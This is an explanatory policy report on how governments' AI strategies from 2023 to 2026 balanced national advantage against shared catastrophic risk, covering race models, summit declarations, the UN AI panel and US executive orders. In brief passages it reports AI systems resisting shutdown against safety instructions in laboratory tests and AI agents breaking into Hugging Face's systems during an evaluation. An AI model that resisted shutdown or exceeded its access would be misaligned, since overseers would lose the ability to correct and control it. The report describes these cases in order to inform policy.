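# How governments' AI strategies weigh national advantage against shared catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

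## What does it mean to weigh national advantage against shared catastrophic risk?

Governments that plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually want their own country to gain from the technology, preferably ahead of others, and also want to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone. In November 2023 the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union all endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), including its view that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The same powers also compete hard. The United States has used export controls and investment restrictions to promote its own industry and keep key inputs from competitors. China and the European Union have launched similar initiatives, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General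 Intelligence*, a study from the US policy institute RAND.

Guarding a laboratory against thieves protects both a country's lead and everyone's safety. But the two aims conflict when a precaution slows development, costs money or reduces military strength, for instance when a safety test would delay a new model by six months while a foreign competitor carries on. The weight a government puts on shared risk is how much of its advantage it will give up for safety.

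### The dangers in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Bletchley signatories defined it as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so a frontier system in 2023 may no longer be one in 2026.

Catastrophic risk, as used here, is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a permanent loss of human control. Scholars use very different thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's definition, which appears in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on the global south and AI, covers anything that could do "serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale". Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count only events that kill at least five billion people. An engineered epidemic that killed fifty million people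 would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second, so when a minister calls a risk "catastrophic" without defining the term, the scale of the disaster is unclear.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, file it under "malicious use". They report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. (Their category of "systemic risks" covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy. European Union law uses the same phrase for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, so the two should not be confused.)

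Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. In practice, the term is used much more broadly. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from public information, called it "poorly defined to date" and said it covers a "very wide spectrum". A chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically counts. A government can therefore mention loss of control without committing itself to the view that AI could permanently end human control.

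Whether pursuing national advantage conflicts with reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on whether the risk is misuse or loss of control. A government can address misuse largely by keeping strong models away from criminals and hostile states, which is compatible with seeking a lead over those states. Loss of control can begin in the country's own best laboratory, and the obvious remedy is for that laboratory to proceed more carefully, which could reduce the country's lead.

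### Why a selfish state accepts too much danger

Economists call a benefit a global public good when no country can be excluded from it and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. A stable climate is the usual example, and safety from a worldwide AI disaster is arguably another. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the familiar result that states together provide too little safety because each can benefit from what the others provide. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already raised the concern that the geopolitical benefits of AI may also make states reluctant to regulate it adequately.

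A simple inequality captures both points. Let G be the gain that a state keeps if it takes some risky step, such as deploying a much stronger model without waiting for tests. Let p be the probability that the step causes a catastrophe and H the worldwide loss if it does, so that pH is the expected loss to the world. The state's own people bear only a share s of that loss. If its government counts nobody else, it goes ahead whenever

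G > s × pH.

A government that counted everyone would set the whole world's gain against the whole of pH.

In a hypothetical case with purely illustrative figures, a state bears a share s of 0.04 of any global loss, roughly the United States' share of world population. Its gain G from going ahead is 1 trillion dollars, and the expected global loss pH is 10 trillion, which could represent a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 trillion. The state's share of the expected loss is 0.04 × 10 trillion, or 0.4 trillion. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it goes ahead and comes out 0.6 trillion better off in expectation, while people elsewhere bear an expected loss of 9.6 trillion. If the whole gain stays at home, the world is 9 trillion worse off.

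If pH rises to 50 trillion, the state's own share becomes 2 trillion, twice what it stands to gain, so self-interest alone gives it reason to hold back. Its incentive changes when pH reaches G divided by s, here 25 trillion. For any pH between 1 trillion and 25 trillion, a selfish state acts against the world's interest. Above 25 trillion the conflict disappears, at least as long as the state has no rival. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with the means and the motive to provide a public good whatever others contribute.

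The result depends heavily on s. The value 0.04 is based on population. On the same basis China, with roughly four times as many people, would reach its switching point at about 6 trillion instead of 25. A rich country that counted lost output instead of lost lives would use a higher s, and at s = 0.1 the first example breaks even exactly. States that act together would use the sum of their shares.

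Shulman and Thornley ran a calculation of this sort on official American figures. They considered a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expected to cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years, and assumed it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At 7 million dollars a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and with a steep discount for the delay, the benefit is 646 billion dollars. The benefit therefore exceeds the cost even if the US government gives no weight to foreign lives. They add that a measure with the same effect that cost 1 trillion dollars would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost.

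The result is less reassuring about AI than it looks. The tenth of a point is a judgement made in the paper, and it covers three dangers together. More importantly, the paper's cost estimate covers money spent on precautions such as vaccines, monitoring and safety research. A government in a technology race worries about falling behind, which it may consider a far greater loss than 400 billion dollars.

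### What changes when a rival may go ahead anyway

Abraham and colleagues dropped the inequality's assumption that the danger goes away if the state holds back. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and wins the larger prize. Accelerating improves a country's odds of being first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c.

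The study's c corresponds to s × pH, and the expected gain from accelerating corresponds to G, so the invented numbers carry over, assuming for simplicity that the rival has the same stakes. With pH at 10 trillion, accelerating gains 1 trillion and costs at most 0.4 trillion, so each country speeds up regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the study's title.

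When pH is 50 trillion, each country's best move is to copy the other. If the rival holds back, accelerating gains 1 trillion but costs 2 trillion, so holding back is better. If the rival accelerates, the 2 trillion is lost either way, and holding back gives up another 1 trillion. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each government expects its rival to do.

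The model relies heavily on the assumption that a single racer produces the entire danger and a second racer adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the things that future models might change. With the invented numbers, a second racer who added more than 25 trillion to the world's expected loss would have reason to stay out even if the rival were already racing. Nobody has a good measurement of whether two hurried AI programmes are much more dangerous than one.

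Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which studies a race that has already begun and leaves the runner-up with almost nothing. The harm from a catastrophe falls equally on both players, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters nobody and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. The argument depends heavily on second place being close to ruin. One remedy Tan proposes is to share the prize, so that losing becomes bearable.

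Other writers think restraint is within reach. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first. They argue that these premises, which might tempt the United States to race, also make the race extremely dangerous and leave the rivals with a problem of trust, in which cooperation is better for both. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's forum post of August 2026, calculates that if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a disaster probability above 10 percent is enough to make mutual restraint stable. A commenter objected that a leader who expected a victorious AI to abolish ageing might value winning far more, which would raise the threshold.

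Much of this disagreement is about how badly the loser fares and whether the race has already started. But in both Abraham and colleagues' model and the forum post, a government that is sure its rival will race has reason to race too, however frightened it is. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint requires each side to be able to verify what the other is doing. A government that publicly promises to win no matter what also gives its rival a reason to hurry.

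### What each kind of text can show

Governments mostly keep their estimates of G, p and H private. Their public texts are the best evidence available, though different texts are evidence of different things.

An international declaration records what every signatory could accept. It is therefore good evidence of common ground, especially when rivals sign the same words, but poor evidence of what any one of them would give up. The wording of the Bletchley Declaration reflects this, since the governments "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve" but leave each country to act according to its own circumstances and laws.

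An executive order is a directive from the US president, mostly to the government's own departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* says an order can have the force of law, but only where the president acts under a power he holds. An older guide from the Service, also titled *Executive Orders* (2014), notes that some orders only set out a policy view in the hope of influencing private citizens. A later president can generally revoke an order, according to a summary reposted by the legal research site beSpacific. An order therefore shows one administration's priorities but is weak evidence of the country's settled position.

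Action plans, such as the American one of July 2025, list what the executive intends to do across many fields. Readers can judge the relative weight of each task by whether the plan names an agency to do it or only expresses support. But a plan needs money, rules or orders to take effect, and officials can quietly drop items.

A leader's speech shows what he wants a particular audience to hear. It can be the earliest sign of a change, but it commits him to very little. The forum post on the prisoner's dilemma notes that Xi Jinping had spoken of "loss of control", but says a layperson hardly knows how to interpret it.

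Binding law comes closest to showing how a government weighs national advantage against shared risk, because lawmakers who require companies to test or report openly accept a burden. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the leading example among the powers compared here. But a statute is a compromise among many parties, its requirements may be light, and lawmakers can postpone them.

Omissions are the hardest part of these strategies to interpret. An industrial plan may leave out catastrophic risk because its writers do not believe in it, or because another ministry covers it in a separate document.

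### Five questions to put to a text

Texts of such different kinds are easier to compare if the reader asks the same questions of each. The five questions below are a reading aid devised for this report, not an established method, and they don't produce a score.

1. What aim does the government state?
2. Which severe harms does it name?
3. Who, in its account, would cause those harms, and who would suffer them?
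4. What does the text make binding, and on whom?
5. What does the government ask of its rivals, or offer them?

A hypothetical strategy might include the sentence "Our nation will lead the world in frontier AI and will work with trusted partners to keep it out of the hands of terrorists." The aim is to lead, which is a position relative to other countries. The only harm mentioned is misuse by terrorists, with no reference to loss of control or to the victims. The sentence also omits the nation's own laboratories as a possible source of danger, and with them any probability of catastrophe that their haste might add. "Will work with" is a promise without a duty or a date. The sentence contains no request or offer to rivals, because "trusted partners" excludes them.

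Replacing "trusted partners" with "every country that trains such models" would change only the fifth of the five answers, but a rival deciding whether to race would read that answer most closely.

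## What have governments jointly declared about catastrophic risk since Bletchley?

Governments have held four summits on advanced AI since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each produced at least one joint text. These texts are not legally binding, so the evidence of how governments weigh shared risk comes from which dangers they agreed to name and who agreed to sign. A second track began at the United Nations (UN) in 2025.

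### Bletchley: agreement on the danger

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. In the text, published by the UK government, they wrote that catastrophic harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", resulting from misuse or from problems of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that amplify disinformation. The declaration contains no estimate of how likely such harm is and no definition of "catastrophic".

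The signatories wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems, which puts laboratories in the signatories' own countries among the possible sources of danger.

The signatories made modest commitments. Their agenda was to build a common scientific understanding of the risks and for each country to develop its own policies. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The signatories also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The declaration includes no inspections, reporting duties or penalties, and the only date it gives is 2024, when the signatories hoped to meet again. In terms of the earlier inequality, they agreed that the expected loss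 to the world, pH, might be large, but none of them offered to give up any part of G, the gain from going ahead.

The summit also produced a testing agreement that sounded firmer than the declaration. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written ministerial statement, the government claimed a "joint agreement" to test frontier models for safety before and after their release. The specific commitments were softer. Countries had committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop state-led testing and research, and the companies present had agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. The minister also acknowledged that participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

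Even this summit had a competitive side. The same statement claimed that the event had established Britain as "a global leader on AI safety". In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the country was "once again leading the world". A host can gain standing from a declaration about shared danger without making anyone less safe.

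### Seoul: ministers define a severe risk

The next summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three texts with two lists of signatories. All three appear in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". Their declaration contains nothing about catastrophe, biological weapons or loss of control.

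Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a more substantive statement the next day. They wrote of "severe risks" where the Bletchley signatories had written of catastrophic harm. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It could also pose one if it had the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. The equivalent phrase at Bletchley was "unintended issues of control".

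The definition covers weapons held by terrorists and other non-state groups, but leaves out governments that use AI to build the same weapons. States found it easier to agree on the danger from non-state groups because none of them would have to admit to causing it.

The ministers also planned to look for thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions. For example, governments might agree that a model reaches a threshold if it lets untrained people complete most of the steps in growing a dangerous pathogen. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

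A common threshold could be especially useful to rivals, who need to verify each other's restraint. If they agreed in advance on when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards, each would at least know what to look for. The Seoul plan fell well short of such an agreement. The ministers attached no consequence to crossing a threshold and left the choice of safeguards to each country and its companies.

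China did not join the plan. Its representatives attended the ministerial meetings but stayed out of the agreements, MLex (2024) reported. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are on it. Wording can't fully account for China's absence. The leaders' declaration calls for promoting "democratic values", which Beijing was unlikely to welcome, but the ministers' statement has no such phrase.

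### Paris: the United States and Britain stay out

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The priorities in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) are wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good jobs, environmental sustainability and international coordination. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. The only kind of risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. The statement has no passage on catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control, and it does not include the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to bring to France.

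China, India, Japan, Canada, Australia and every member of the European Union signed. The first published list has 57 countries, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia, along with international bodies and private organisations. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), published two days after the summit, put the number of countries at 61.

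The United States and Britain did not sign. Reuters reported that the Americans gave no immediate reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest".

Vice President JD Vance set out the American view in a speech on the second day. He began, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" (CyberScoop, 2025). "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (Washington Times, 2025). He told the audience that the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories.

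*Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists the four priorities Vance set out: American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI should be free of ideological bias, and the technology should create jobs. Under the first, Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse by foreign adversaries. The four priorities do not include loss of control or any danger that might start in an American laboratory.

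Supporters and reporters both saw Vance's speech as a turning point. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed it as a rejection of European-style precaution. The Associated Press (2025) described a three-way rift in which the United States took a hands-off approach, Europe tightened its rules and China expanded quickly through state-backed companies.

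Vance's speech is better evidence of how much weight Washington gave to catastrophic risk than the missing US signature on the Paris statement. The statement asked governments to do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, so whether a government signed it shows little about how much it cared. Vance presented caution as something that could make a country lose the race, treating safety and winning as conflicting goals, which the Bletchley signatories had carefully avoided.

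### New Delhi: everyone signs

A year later, at the AI Impact Summit of 18 and 19 February 2026, the split had apparently ended. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Israel and Iran. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91, so a few more endorsements probably came in afterwards.

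The declaration aims to spread the benefits of AI, and its seven themes include skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and cheaper access to computing. It comes closest to addressing danger in a short section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", where the signatories noted that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the text, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week strong on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

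The table sets the texts side by side. The last column is only a rough guide, since the texts differ in length and purpose.

| Text | Main aim | Severe harms it covers | Who signed | Uses of "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safe AI for the good of all | Catastrophic harm through misuse or problems of control | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | 18 |
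| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | None | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and UK | 4 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | The same three goals, with practical steps | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK | 22 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | None | About 60 countries and the EU, including China | 1 |
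| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Shared benefits and wider access | None | 87 countries and the EU at first count, including the US, UK and China | 0 |

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the leading models, but only the Bletchley and New Delhi summit texts have both countries as signatories. Of those two, only the Bletchley text, now almost three years old, mentions catastrophe.

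Common ground tends to shrink as more governments sign, and a government without a frontier laboratory may reasonably care more about affordable access than about thresholds. But the number of signatories can't be the whole explanation, because Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul ministers' statement, including its passage about models that copy themselves without permission. The Paris signatories referred back to the earlier work, but the New Delhi text does not mention Bletchley or Seoul.

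### Catastrophic risk returns at the United Nations

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in which 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The Paris signatories had already reaffirmed their support for both. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At the same meeting, the American delegation called for a vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it, but did not call for one on the AI resolution.

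The United States had hardened its position by 12 February 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's members. It asked for a recorded vote, and the appointments passed 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine's delegate explained that he objected to the Russian nominee, not to the Panel itself. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

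That is an unusually direct statement of the trade-off, and the Panel has no regulatory power; it publishes scientific assessments. Little more than a week after the vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, with its repeated assurances that everything was voluntary. This suggests that the United States objected to a standing international body that might gain a say over the technology, even if at first it could only write reports.

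China supported the Panel, but its representative asked the members to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries to develop and use AI) as a "core issue". The UN track was therefore never solely about catastrophic risk, and the 2025 resolution also covers sustainable development and digital divides.

The Panel's early work nonetheless put catastrophic risk back on the agenda. Its preliminary report went to all 193 member states in July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reported a warning from co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, whether through malicious users or by itself. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that "control is not guaranteed",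 according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She added that the Panel had included only findings with broad scientific support.

Saying there is no guarantee is a weaker claim than a forecast, and it is compatible with a small probability of disaster. The members reported that AI systems in laboratory settings had violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes their description of an "evidence dilemma", in which "it might be too late" to make the decisions that matter by the time there is proof of a danger.

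That summer, AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the breach and announced the brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio explained that loss of control, as researchers had long warned, requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, which covers a temporary failure in one company as well as a permanent one. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat that uncertainty as reassurance.

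The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, though he promised that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reported both the speech and the Security Council meeting that followed on 23 September.

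The UN Security Council had first met on AI in 2023, when China's delegate said the technology must not become a "runaway horse" and the US delegate warned against using it to censor people. This time the Council heard from company heads as well as from Bengio. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic identified misuse and loss of control as the two main global risks and said that AI could threaten all of humanity if badly managed. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists his proposals as narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology; and common standards for testing models.

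The first proposal, a ban on AI-made biological weapons, is the easiest for rivals to accept because it would barely reduce the leading countries' advantage. Common tests for loss of control would be harder to accept, because a country's best model might fail them, which could delay its release.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed with part of the diagnosis. He argued that the "biggest risk" was the unequal distribution of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, companies and countries, and he warned against decisions based on fear. His company had been the victim, so he is unlikely to be ignoring the danger, but it also has a commercial interest in that argument because its business is built on openly shared models.

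The governments took familiar positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and international cooperation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), France called for an international framework, and the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. As a permanent member, the United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so a binding rule would need its consent. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met the following day and discussed AI.

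### Did the work move into technical bodies?

Taken on their own, the summit texts suggest that governments warned of catastrophe in 2023, defined it more carefully in 2024 and then dropped the subject. One reply is that leaders' declarations were never the place for detailed work, which continued among specialists.

The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley as the "State of the Science" report. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead it, with advisers from the participating countries, and every country at the summit, including China, welcomed the idea. An interim edition was ready for Seoul, where ministers resolved to support further reports and expected the final version before Paris. The edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues came out in 2026, the same year that the New Delhi declaration did not use the word "risk". Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so the same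 scientific concerns now reach governments through two channels.

Governments have also formed a network of AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models. Britain announced the first one around the time of Bletchley and renamed it in 2025. In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the European Union stated a "shared ambition" to link such bodies. They intended to exchange information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and design tests together. They also planned to use the International AI Safety Report to "guide and align" their policies, where appropriate.

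Governments have kept studying catastrophic risk, and the science is considerably more concrete than it was in 2023. Scientists can improve the estimates of p and H, the probability and size of a catastrophe, but governments have to agree on how much of a national lead each should give up when the estimates are high.

These bodies also lack full support from the governments that matter most. China did not sign the Seoul annex, and the United States voted against the UN Panel's appointment. On testing, the UN Panel found that existing safety tools often depend on limited data that companies choose to disclose, and that many countries lack the capacity to assess advanced models themselves.

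Ministers at Seoul set out to agree on the level at which a model's abilities become a severe risk, which would have linked the science to national policy. Neither of the two summit declarations since then contains such a level, so when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, governments had no threshold from the summits by which to judge how serious the break-in was.

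## How did United States strategy change between the 2023 executive order and the 2025 AI Action Plan?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and by July 2025 his administration's declared aim was to win the AI race. It kept some of Biden's precautions, though often for different reasons, and dropped others.

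### A duty to report

Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered far more than severe danger, with eight principles that included workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy as well as security. Its rules for the most powerful models depended on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

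Biden's three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example brought loss of control into an American legal definition almost seven months before the Seoul ministers described it. Adding safeguards to a model did not exempt it from the definition.

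The order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing such models or clearly intended to. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the parameters, which are all a thief would need to copy the model), and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to cover any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software exploits and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

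The Commerce Department was to define which models the reporting duty covered. Until then, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26 threshold in about eleven and a half days.

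These reporting duties required companies to disclose information, but not to pass a test or wait for permission before releasing a model. In terms of the inequality set out earlier, the government would learn more about p and H, the probability and size of a catastrophe, while companies kept nearly all of G, the gain from going ahead.

The duty's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, and its stated purpose was to keep safe and reliable AI available, including for national defence. The strictest American safety rule of the period was therefore already based on national security. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines, a measure aimed at hostile hackers.

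Biden also called for American leadership in the 2023 order, writing that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". But he wrote that leadership meant building safeguards and promoting them abroad as well as advancing the technology. His administration would seek to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The order set no programme or deadline for working with competitors, but it did treat them as possible partners in safety.

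### Leading and safety in one memorandum

Order 14110 had called for a memorandum on national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave agencies three objectives: to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to keep building a framework for governing AI internationally.

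The memorandum's third section most clearly links the two halves of the first objective, presenting risk management as one way to stay ahead. The section's stated purpose is to "preserve and expand United States advantages in AI" by promoting competition at home, protecting American AI from foreign spies and managing risks to safety. Biden's officials argued that testing would help preserve American leadership, as the country's standards had done for earlier technologies.

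They also argued the reverse, that leadership would produce safety. An American lead would let "like-minded entities" reduce the risks of misuse and accidents together, while ceding the edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". The argument has merit, because a country that is comfortably ahead can be careful without losing its lead. But it only works if the leader actually gives up some of its lead to be careful, and the sections on American AI development set no condition under which anyone would slow down.

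Readers at the time differed over which half mattered more. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) wrote that the memorandum showed the administration took the threat of losing the global race seriously. *Noteworthy* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, introduced it as an attempt to balance advanced AI with national security and human rights.

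The memorandum was most specific on testing. It made the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body inside Commerce's standards agency, the main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested before or after release. Within 180 days, and "subject to private sector cooperation", the institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release. It would look for four abilities:

- aiding offensive cyber operations;
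- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automating the creation of other models with such abilities.

The last two concern what a system might do with little or no human direction. The Department of Energy was to examine nuclear and radiological dangers, and the National Security Agency was to run classified tests of cyber abilities.

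The 2023 order required labs to hand over their own test results, but the 2024 memorandum let them refuse government testing. The institute also had to send the president a yearly summary of the government's test findings. The first was due on 21 July 2025, 270 days after the memorandum was signed and two days before Trump's AI Action Plan appeared.

### Rationing chips

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on who abroad could buy the advanced chips that frontier models need. The rule also controlled the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

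The rule barred exports to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, capped them for about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The regulation's text, held in Georgetown University's AGORA archive of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required buyers who used the exemption for allies to certify that, without American permission, they would not pass the chips on to companies based elsewhere or rent them out for training controlled models. It also allowed controlled weights to go to an allied company's foreign site only if the site met security standards.

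Under the Diffusion Framework, American chipmakers would lose sales, but the country would gain a wider lead and face less risk of theft or misuse abroad. If an American company trained a dangerous model in the United States, the rule limited only where the model's weights could be sent.

Trump's Commerce Department also announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, told its staff not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule was itself a plan for keeping rivals behind, so Trump's reversal was more than a turn from safety towards competition.

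### Dominance as policy

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled other actions (notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which set out what would replace the old policy. Summaries often merge the two orders, as an entry in the OECD's policy database (2026) does.

*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14179, made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Biden had also wanted the country to lead, but his idea of leadership included building safeguards and promoting them to the rest of the world, and the new order's did not. The only trait it required of AI systems was freedom from "ideological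 bias or engineered social agendas", and it did not discuss any danger from AI.

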